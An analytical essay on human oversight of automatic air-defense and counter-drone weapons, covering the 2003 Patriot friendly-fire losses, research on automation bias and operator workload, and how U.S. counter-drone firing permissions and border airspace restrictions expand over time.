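The best-documented failures of this kind of supervision involved Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator can only veto an engagement. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a U.S. Army Research Laboratory psychologist who had studied the system since the late 1970s, traces this mode to Safeguard. That American system of the early 1970s was designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a high risk of error was acceptable, but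 Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time for a person to direct each engagement. Hawley thought the apparent success made the Army trust the mode too much, and he warned in a 1992 paper that this would lead to trouble.

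Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was descending toward its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reports that the battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at it. The Patriot crew sent an electronic challenge, received no reply and launched in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed. The Tornado's descent matched the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered the many types in the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have.

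The crew had almost nothing that might have made them doubt the screen. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used had not been loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Planners had also drawn the return route without allowing for the Patriot batteries' arcs of fire.

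According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army, puts the time at less than ten seconds. Ten seconds would be too short even for the 11-second check in the example. A minute would be long enough, but a crew that saw no reason for doubt would not have started the check. The British inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified the track as the flight path changed.

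### The second look

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before each shot.

In April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The tactical director, who controlled several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and had forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile used its own seeker in the last part of its flight, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 where the ballistic missile was supposed to be, and hit it, killing the pilot.

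U.S. Central Command gave a somewhat different account, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. On either account, people at more than one post accepted the track. Adding people does little to prevent a mistake if they all rely on the same faulty data.

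An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought the evidence available after the launch was enough to justify stopping the missile. Hawley calls this hindsight. In the seconds the missile was in flight, the officer would have had to realize that an order to prepare had caused a launch, and then that the target was false.

### Trained to trust

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion, and two of them, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. As a share of flights, the error rate was far lower. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. The batteries engaged all nine, and none caused damage. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile and 60 batteries watching them, even a very rare error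 was likely to bring down a friendly aircraft.

The automatic mode therefore did well at the job it was built for. But a supervisor needs to know how likely the target now on the screen is to be hostile, and the 18 percent comes closer to measuring that than the count of sorties does.

The British inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Hawley writes that their instruction relied on fixed drills and that the Army habitually assigned inexperienced people to key posts. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) added that officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied".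 *Machine Failing* (2024) gives more weight to how the military buys and develops software than to training. Hawley partly agrees, since the Army did most of its serious testing too late to redesign anything.

Even a well-trained supervisor has to be alert at the right moment. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring and that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

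The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's fire in the theater, responded by barring the batteries from engaging without its specific approval, even in self-defense. That prevented another mistaken launch, but it left too little time to stop a ballistic missile, and the batteries fired no more missiles in the campaign. Hawley thinks it was luck that Iraq launched no more either. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements.

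The U.S. Army reported in December 2004 that it had changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. It also developed a coordination center at the battalion command post to bring more people and information to each decision. In a 2006 test of new software, however, errors like those of 2003 were still frequent. The unit in the test had been slow to learn the system, so the results do not show how much the software contributed to the errors. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, but it had not made their training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert.

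Hawley accepts some automatic fire. He thinks a supervisor who intervenes too often when many ballistic missiles attack at once is also a danger, because the defense may be overwhelmed. The Defense Science Board likewise accepted that heavy missile attacks need a largely automatic system, but it wanted operators to have more control when friendly aircraft and enemy missiles share the sky, as they did in 2003.

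### When people follow the machine

The Patriot crews' readiness to believe the screen is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias in two simulations of drone warfare. In one, 135 people each made 12 decisions. For each decision, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to say which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and they could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

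The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. When it agreed, they kept their answer in 98.8 percent of cases. Participants had unlimited time to decide, so haste does not explain the reversals, and the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Uncertainty explains some of the reversals, because participants could not look at the marked images again and were more likely to change their answer when they were less confident. A supervisor with a live camera on the target would have more evidence to rely on.

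Following a good machine can also be sensible. Suppose an automatic gun chooses correctly in 980 of 1,000 engagements, and its supervisor judges targets with the 72 percent accuracy that Holbrook and colleagues' participants had before the robot spoke. A supervisor who always acted on that judgment would stop 14 of the 20 wrong shots, but also 274 of the 980 right ones. An air defender in a raid would not accept that trade-off, so the supervisor will learn to leave the gun alone. A veto is useful only if it rests on information the gun lacks, such as a flight plan or a call from the control tower.

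Other evidence suggests that soldiers can be skeptical of a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 military field study, participants considered an ethical dilemma with advice from a robot or a person. Many of those with the robot questioned its moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. People feel entitled to an opinion on a moral question, though, and few feel that way about whether a radar track is a missile. The participants' written explanations are also weaker evidence than the actions of Holbrook and colleagues' participants.

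### Watching many machines

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) reports the most encouraging experiment on supervision. Six certified pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas for two one-hour sessions. The drones flew themselves, while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause the whole system. One session averaged about 30 drones in the air, and the other about 76, with a peak of 96. The pilots' workload, measured by wearable sensors, did not differ significantly between the sessions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots also understood the situation well.

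Adams and colleagues had expected workload to grow slowly with the number of drones, because people become efficient at scanning a screen. They modeled it as

w = a(1 + 0.5 ln n)

where a is the workload of monitoring one drone and n the number of drones. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises w by only about 17 percent. Vetoes do not get cheaper in this way. If each doubtful track needs an 11-second check, four of them need 44 seconds.

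The pilots did less well when they had to notice a change. They knew the weather report would change within a given 20-minute period, but some took a long time to see the new text, and a few had still not paused the system more than two minutes later. The guns in the example would have started 24 engagements by then. Six pilots are too few to rule out a difference in workload, and Wing has a commercial interest in showing that one person can manage many drones.

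In military field trials for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one person supervised a similar number, 100 air and ground robots of different kinds. The supervisor's workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating uncrewed systems. The supervisor could manage the robots, at least for a time, but would have had little attention to spare for a doubtful target.

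Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people cope with sudden changes in the number of drones. They showed seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors to 34 people recruited online. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its color without automated help. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it rose by eight or more, accuracy fell, and participants described surprise and even panic. Spotting a missing dot is only loosely related to air defense, but the result supports the idea that a bunched raid is harder to handle than its average rate implies, even apart from the lack of time.

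Researchers call the number of machines one person can handle "fan-out". *FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising drone fleets, describes estimating it from the time a drone can operate unattended and the time an operator needs to deal with it. If a drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs ten seconds of it, one operator can manage about six. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one number for all swarms, because the limit varies with the task, the controls and the swarm's behavior. An automatic engagement that is over in five seconds would end before the operator could finish even one ten-second check.

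Other experiments resemble an air defender's screen more closely but leave out the conditions that make a raid difficult. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, participants supervised an automated monitor that was right 50 to 90 percent of the time. The screen never showed more than ten targets, and the researchers kept alerts at least five seconds apart so that the windows would seldom overlap. Twelve engagements spaced like that are the easiest case in the earlier table. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* kept more than 15 aircraft in a simulated air traffic sector and had the automation malfunction for eight minutes, but participants never had more than three conflicts to solve at a time. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* also used simulated air traffic, with 204 students split evenly between less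 and more automation. It studied how people perform when they have to take over again, which is slower work than stopping a gun.

Trained military operators are hard to recruit for such research. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* studied specialists who searched for undersea threats with imperfect automatic cues. They were available only for a limited training period, so the study could not also test them without the cues when they were tired and had to use an earlier study for comparison instead. None of these experiments had a trained crew supervise a dozen automatic engagements that began together, with a friendly aircraft among the targets.

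### Remedies that return a decision, and remedies that save effort

One remedy is to show the supervisor only the doubtful cases. If the guns flagged two of their 12 engagements and held fire on those, the supervisor would have an average of 30 seconds for each, enough for a proper check. The supervisor would then decide only those two, and the guns would carry out the other ten without a human decision on each.

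Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, built a system of this kind for search and rescue. Its software rates a clue's relevance and its own confidence, and the drone then acts alone, asks other drones for help or refers the decision to a person. These ratings can be unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, a language model gave opposite answers when asked twice whether a damaged blue bicycle was relevant to the search for a cyclist on a red one. A filter based on confidence works only if the machine's confidence ratings are reliable, and the Patriot computer classified the Tornado as a missile that met every criterion. A better trigger would not depend on the machine's confidence. For example, the system could refer any track that has no transponder reply and is descending toward a friendly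 runway, which would have covered the Tornado.

Grouping targets mostly saves the supervisor effort. If one drone in a group of four is friendly, the supervisor must either let it be shot down or spare the three attackers. Hunt and colleagues note that displays that summarize a swarm can reduce workload, though operators often still want to see individual drones. Grouping gives the supervisor a meaningful decision when the doubt is about the whole group, for example when four tracks might be a returning patrol.

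If an automatic pause holds the gun's fire until a person releases it, the supervisor is approving shots again, which limits how fast the gun can respond. Keeping Patriot's launchers on standby was such a pause, and it failed because the order that ended it sounded like an order to get ready. A control that releases an automatic weapon should be labeled "fire" and should show the target it will release the weapon against. A pause can help even if the supervisor does nothing useful with it, since a few more seconds of radar data might have shown that the Tornado was not a threat. A short pause adds little risk against a slow drone, but against a real anti-radiation missile it could get the crew killed.

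Training on system failures can help a supervisor make better use of the time available, because someone who has seen the gun mistake a helicopter for a drone knows what to look for. The Defense Science Board called for Patriot simulations with confusing scenarios and surprises. Hawley similarly wants "tough cases" that teach crews when to trust the system. There is little evidence that this works. Operators still made errors like those of 2003 when tests departed from the script, but the Army had never fully adopted the training Hawley recommended. He also warns that it is hard to simulate the extreme situations in which a supervisor matters most.

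### How many engagements one person can supervise

The experiments do not establish how many simultaneous engagements one person can supervise. The figures of 76 and 100 should not be used in an air defense order, because they are for machines that mostly needed nothing from their supervisor. Dividing the time in which a stop would still work by the time a check takes gives only an upper limit. With the invented 11-second check, a supervisor could deal with at most two doubtful missile engagements in a 25-second window, five in the minute that, according to the British inquiry, the Tornado's attackers had, and none in the five seconds before a gun fires. Fatigue, boredom and surprise would lower the first two limits.

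An army could replace such estimates with measurements by inserting simulated friendly aircraft into exercises without warning and counting how many of the resulting engagements the supervisor stops. It would need many trials, because a supervisor who misses one in ten would still stop 30 in a row about 4 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 30 would not quite rule out that miss rate. The engagements would also have to come close together and late in a long, quiet shift, because a veto is most likely to fail under those conditions.

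## Do the limits of place and time hold?

If a supervisor can check only a few doubtful targets, most of the protection must come from the limits written into the order. All three views of advance permission depend on those limits to some degree. Even the critics could accept an order that covers ten minutes of closed airspace, so it matters whether such a permission is later extended to more places or longer periods.

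In the earlier example, one harmless aircraft enters a zone at sea every 50 hours. A half-hour permission to fire there exposes 0.01 harmless aircraft to fire on average, but keeping the zone open for 30 days exposes about 14. This can happen without anyone being reckless if officers keep renewing a reasonable decision.

Armies at war rarely publish their firing orders. The United States has published more about defending its own territory, where it has loosened its counter-drone rules since late 2025. None of the American cases involves a mass raid, so they are better evidence of how standing authority spreads than of how a half-hour engagement zone works under attack.

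### Beyond the fence line

American troops at home act against drones mainly under section 130i of the U.S. Code's title on the armed forces, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets the secretary of defense authorize troops, civilian staff and trained contractors to track, jam or seize a drone that threatens certain protected facilities, or to destroy it with "reasonable force".

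Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed new guidance under this law on 8 December 2025, replacing about ten older memoranda. The guidance removes an earlier rule that limited a commander's defensive area to the installation's fence line, according to *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland*, a release from the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. It also covers mobile assets, so the defended area can move.

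Commanders want the extra distance because it gives them time. Suppose a base has a radius of 3 kilometers and its commander may now act up to 2 kilometers beyond the fence. A quadcopter flying at 20 meters per second takes 100 seconds to cross the added strip. But the defended area grows from 28 to 79 square kilometers, and the commander does not control who lives, drives or flies a drone in the added area. Doubling the strip to 4 kilometers would double the extra time but more than double the added area, from 50 to 126 square kilometers.

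The installation commander decides whether a drone is a threat, based on the "totality of circumstances". Unauthorized surveillance of a protected facility now counts as a threat, even if the drone never crosses the fence. The secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force decide which facilities qualify for protection, and they can delegate that decision to their service chiefs.

The Department of War "intentionally did not provide overly prescriptive engagement criteria", to leave commanders flexible. There is a good argument for this, since a rule based on height and distance from the fence could treat a drone hovering over a weapons store at 3 a.m. the same as one photographing a house for sale next to the base at noon. A sensible commander would treat them differently. However, two commanders can also treat the same drone differently, and a reviewer has no fixed standard for judging either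 of them wrong.

The test also fits badly with advance permission, because nobody can weigh all the circumstances of a drone that has not yet appeared. A commander who ordered guards to fire on every unidentified drone within 2 kilometers for the next month would be weighing almost none of them. Read strictly, the guidance sets only loose limits on place but still requires a judgment about each drone. A commander might get around this by writing local procedures that turn the judgment into a checklist, such as "any drone that stays over the fuel store for more than a minute", and let guards fire without asking. The Pentagon's two public summaries of the guidance do not rule that out.

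### What commanders must write down

Under a 2024 provision printed in the notes to Title 10 of the U.S. Code, each installation commander had 60 days to issue operating procedures for the base. Congress had also given the Pentagon until April 2025 to issue the guidance itself, which came more than seven months late. Under Section 130i, the guidance must require due consideration of injuries and property damage, and of warning the drone's operator first when practicable.

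Neither public summary mentions a requirement that the local procedures state hours, a boundary or an end date, and neither gives an expiry date for the guidance itself. The only fixed date the public can see is in the law, which ends the whole authority on 31 December 2030. That is five years after Hegseth signed the guidance, so it limits Congress's grant of power but hardly limits any commander's permission to fire.

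The Pentagon's old rules were inconsistent. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) describes more than 20 policy documents, most of them secret and some contradictory. Officials in the same service interpreted them differently. The Pentagon's policy office and the services kept separate lists of protected facilities that did not match. A large share of installations had no approval to use counter-drone equipment, though every installation kept its right of self-defense.

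Some widening therefore repaired real gaps. But the inspector general had asked for a single policy with clear roles, responsibilities and authorities, and discretion without detailed criteria provides less clarity than that. In April 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General announced a new evaluation, *Evaluation of the Military Services' Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), to find out how far the services had carried out the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems.

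### Approval to field a weapon is not permission to fire it

Bases need approval before they can use a counter-drone system. In a memorandum dated 28 September 2026, which the Pentagon released on 2 October, Hegseth required officials to treat delay in handling requests for this approval as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

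According to the Pentagon release reprinted as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), officials must reuse earlier approvals and test data for comparable cases. They generally have ten days for a legal review, and they may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. When tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable, they should use interim, conditional or time-bound approvals.

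These approvals consider such things as radio frequencies, software security and safety. They settle whether a base may operate a type of system, but not whether a guard may shoot at a particular drone. The memorandum leaves the rules for operational use unchanged, including those under section 130i.

Suppose a base receives a gun under a 90-day approval. The approval limits how long the gun may be in service, but not how long a permission to fire may last within that period. If a drone appears on day 30, the guards still need permission to fire, either given in advance or from someone with engagement authority at the time. That permission could last ten minutes or the whole 90 days. On day 91 they may not use the gun, even if their permission to fire would otherwise last for months.

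Faster fielding still matters for permission to fire, because a commander with no gun has no reason to write a weapons-free order. The memorandum should give more commanders a reason. It also changes the incentives of the officials who review requests. An official who refuses must send written reasons to the task force, and if nobody acts within 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. On 5 November, Hegseth issued a corrected copy that mainly changed which lawyers receive completed reviews (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Under this version, officials must record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts mention no matching duty to record the risk of approving a request.

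### Closed skies over Texas

Three airspace restrictions along the Mexican border in 2026 show how limits of place and time work in practice. The weapons there were lasers, but guns raise the same questions of who may fire, where and for how long.

The first case began when the Pentagon let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the American border agency, use a counter-drone laser near El Paso without notifying the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). CBP fired it at what it thought was a drug cartel's drone. The target appears to have been a party balloon, according to an official quoted in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), but Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the shot hit nothing. On 10 February the FAA closed the airspace within 10 miles of El Paso's airport, up to 17,999 feet, according to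 TWZ's *Claims Swirl Around Government’s Response To Cartel Drone Threat* (2026). It planned a ten-day closure but reopened the airspace within hours.

On 26 February the military shot down a CBP drone with a laser near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The agencies called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace. The FAA widened its restriction around Fort Hancock and set it to run until 24 June, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site.

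In October the FAA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security went further and barred unauthorized drones from a strip extending one nautical mile north of the border and up to an altitude of 400 feet, according to *DOT, DoW, DHS Join Forces to Protect Southern Border Airspace* (2026). Ryan (2026) pointed out in *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* that the announcement gave no end date.

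| Measure | Area | Duration | Trigger | Authority | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base guidance | Protected sites and ground beyond the fence | No public end date | A drone the commander judges a threat | Installation commander | Wider than earlier policy |
| El Paso closure | 10 miles around the airport, to 17,999 feet | Ten days planned | Laser use without notice to the FAA | FAA | Ended within hours |
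| Fort Hancock restriction | Airspace around the town | About four months | Military shot down a CBP drone | FAA | Area widened in February |
| Border drone ban | One nautical mile deep, to 400 feet | No stated end | Cartel drones | FAA, with two other departments | In force from 16 October |

If the October strip runs along the whole border, roughly 1,950 miles, it covers about 2,200 square miles, more than five times the area closed around El Paso. It is too low to affect airliners, which may be why it can last despite its size. The El Paso closure stopped flights to a city of nearly 700,000 people, so there was immediate pressure to end it.

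Like the closed airspace over the Navy's submarine bases, these restrictions do not permit anyone to shoot. But they change how someone with that permission sees a drone, because an unauthorized drone in a closed strip is already breaking a rule. Hegseth made this connection when he said that the October ban gave commanders "greater decision space". CBP's drone at Fort Hancock shows the risk of relying on such a ban. A ban on unauthorized drones does not apply to the government's own drones, which troops may fail to recognize.

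### Why permissions widen

Commanders expect more blame for a missed drone than for an unnecessary permission. If a drone hits a barracks, as at Tower 22, investigators will ask why nobody acted. Renewing an unneeded permission usually has no consequences unless the crew shoots down the wrong aircraft. The wording of the November memorandum adds to the pressure to approve requests, because an official who refuses one creates a record containing the word "risk".

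Renewal then does the rest. Suppose a permission lasts 30 days and the officer who reviews it refuses to renew it 5 percent of the time. On average it will last for

L = 30 / 0.05 = 600 days

which is about 20 months, and it has a 54 percent chance of surviving its first twelve renewals. If the reviewer refused half the time, the average would be 60 days. The order has the same expiry date in both cases, so an outsider who reads only the order cannot tell how temporary the permission is.

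Both good and bad results can be used to justify extending a permission. The military first used its laser against drones in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 and 26 August, and shot down 11 in less than two weeks. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026) quotes officials who say the number of drones probing the border there fell by about 75 percent. The laser may have caused the fall, or operators may have moved elsewhere or paused. Unless someone decides beforehand what number would end the permission, an officer can take a fall as proof that it works and should continue, and a rise as proof that the border needs it even more.

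Boundaries can also widen without anyone deciding to move them. An Air Force manual on small drones once limited an installation commander's authority to the installation. The January 2025 edition dropped the limit but did not expressly extend the authority. In *Untangling the Spider's Web* (2025), Air Force lawyers Cane and Liechty noted this and read the silence as an opening for broader authority. Eleven months after that edition, Hegseth's guidance expressly allowed commanders to act beyond the fence. The guidance also replaced several policy zones with two, Zone 1 and Zone 2, to simplify engagements inside and outside the installation. The public fact sheet does not define them, so a hobbyist flying nearby cannot tell where Zone 2 ends.

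The range of targets can also grow. Officials told Congress that sensors had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 meters of the southern border in the last six months of 2024. Cartels use some of them to watch border agents. If surveillance of a protected site counts as a threat, a permission meant for armed drones could come to cover many that only carry cameras. A commander might have good reasons to stop those drones too, but the expected harm from a camera is much smaller and justifies less danger to people on the ground.

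### What pulls them back

Air traffic was the strongest constraint in the Texas cases. The military must formally notify the FAA when it takes counter-drone action in American airspace, and the FAA can close airspace on its own authority. An uncoordinated shot can therefore lead to a public airspace closure within hours. The Pentagon and the FAA coordinated on laser tests after the two closures, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026).

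Section 130i gives this check only weak legal force. If the secretary of transportation warns that the Pentagon's methods would harm civil aviation safety, the secretary of defense must consult on how to reduce the harm, but the transportation secretary has no veto. In November 2026 five departments signed an agreement under which the FAA will quickly review the safety of proposed counter-drone systems. The FAA can add its own protective measures, "including restricting airspace", according to the officials' statement quoted in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). The departments have not published the agreement.

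Restricting airspace, however, protects pilots by moving them away from the weapon but doesn't restrict the weapon itself. Emptier skies also make it easier to justify firing freely. A closure that lasts for hours costs an airport so much that officials want to end the shooting quickly, but a long closure over empty land may make them less eager to end it.

Accidents had a similarly mixed effect. The shootdown at Fort Hancock led Senator Tammy Duckworth to demand independent investigations. Federal officials later cleared the laser for use in the area after a safety assessment, and by early September crews were using it regularly, in regular coordination with the FAA. The mistakes led to better procedures, which supported wider use. That is a reasonable way to learn, as long as the lessons improve how crews identify friendly drones as well as how they protect airliners. The Cipher Brief's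 *Defending the Homeland*, an opinion article published soon after the El Paso closure, predicted a series of similar episodes.

Courts usually rule too late to narrow a permission. Section 130i lets victims claim compensation for lost property, injury or death, but a claim does not suspend an order. In Poland, prosecutors closed the Wyryki case a year after the missile hit the house. Law has more effect when it puts another authority in charge of the ground. The Posse Comitatus Act bars American troops from doing police work, and on many roads outside a base the state has sole power to make and enforce the law. Cane and Liechty therefore want bases to sign agreements with local police, who would take over when a drone leaves the base's zone. Commanders would then have a reason to respect the boundary of the zone, because they would have to hand over to the police there.

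Scarce ammunition also limits a permission to fire. A crew with eight interceptors cannot fire at every unidentified drone for a month, so the commander has to choose targets carefully. Cheap interceptor drones and gun rounds weaken this limit, and a laser with a steady power supply nearly removes it. Cheaper shots help greatly in a raid, but they also remove a reason for restraint on quiet days.

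### Expiry and renewal

Section 130i is a useful test of automatic expiry. An earlier version protected facilities for nine kinds of mission, and the authority for five of them was due to end in 2020. Congress moved that date to 2023 and then to 2026. In December 2025 it rewrote the law, set a single end date in 2030, and raised the number of missions to eleven. One of the new categories can include any closed Pentagon site that the secretary certifies as critical to national defense.

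An expiry date does not guarantee that a permission ends, but it creates an occasion to bargain over it. Congress extended the authority each time and also widened it, but the deadline made Congress reopen the text, and it attached conditions. The 2030 date covers all eleven missions, including those that previously had no end date. The new law drops a clause that let the president extend the authority by 180 days, and it requires public reports on each year's counter-drone activity. The Air Force manual had no deadline, and its boundary disappeared in a routine new edition.

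Time limits also work better where permission can safely lapse. A base in the United States whose permission expires overnight can still defend itself against an attack, and on most nights no attack comes. It can therefore use short permissions that end unless renewed, while a unit under nightly attack needs the next permission ready before the last one ends.

Sending renewals to a higher commander can help, but only if that commander faces different pressures. The Pentagon's October memorandum sends stalled requests up the chain to overcome caution and get them approved. Escalation could instead be used to restrain permissions. A base commander might issue a ten-minute permission alone, need a superior's agreement for a day, and need the FAA's agreement as well for a month. Longer permissions would then involve more people who are responsible for aircraft and not only for the base.

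Changes of command should have their own rule. The 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief officers on counter-drone policy before they take command of an American installation. Officers who took command during the 60 days allowed for writing local procedures also had to issue them personally, but those who arrive later can inherit a predecessor's procedures without reissuing them. If the procedures lapsed 60 days after each change of command, the new commander would have to read them, understand the weapon and sign, which would address much of the concern behind the tracing test.

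### Logs and reviews

Section 130i now requires the Pentagon to publish each year how many times it acted against drones, what methods it used, and whether it destroyed any drone improperly. The first report was due in mid-June 2026. The reports could expose mistakes if they separate shooting from jamming. They would be of little help to a reviewer judging whether a particular permission was still necessary.

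To help a commander decide whether to renew a permission, a log has to include the occasions when nobody fired. Suppose a base keeps a weapons-free permission ready for 90 days. Its log records 200 unidentified drones, no attacks and no shots, and later checks find that 180 of the drones were harmless. Those entries support a return to weapons tight. A log of shots alone would be blank, which would make the permission easy to renew. Even the fuller log can't settle the matter, because a base with a 1 percent chance of attack each day would still have about a 40 percent chance of going 90 days without one. The commander has to weigh the log against intelligence about who might attack.

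The rate at the border, eleven drones in just under two weeks, is less than one a day, so a small team could check each shot against radar data, flight plans and wreckage before the next. During a wave of forty drones, the team could not do this and would have to review the whole period of permission instead. That review should still finish before the permission is next renewed for a long period.

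The reviewers should come from outside the unit that fired, because that unit has the most to lose from finding a mistake. They also need the power to suspend the advance permission. After a crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, each shot could require approval until the reviewers know why it happened, except in self-defense. In Texas, the FAA came closest to imposing such a pause when it closed the airspace, but it could only move aircraft out of the way. A reviewer who could suspend the permission would stop the crew from firing without approval for each shot, and would leave the airspace open.
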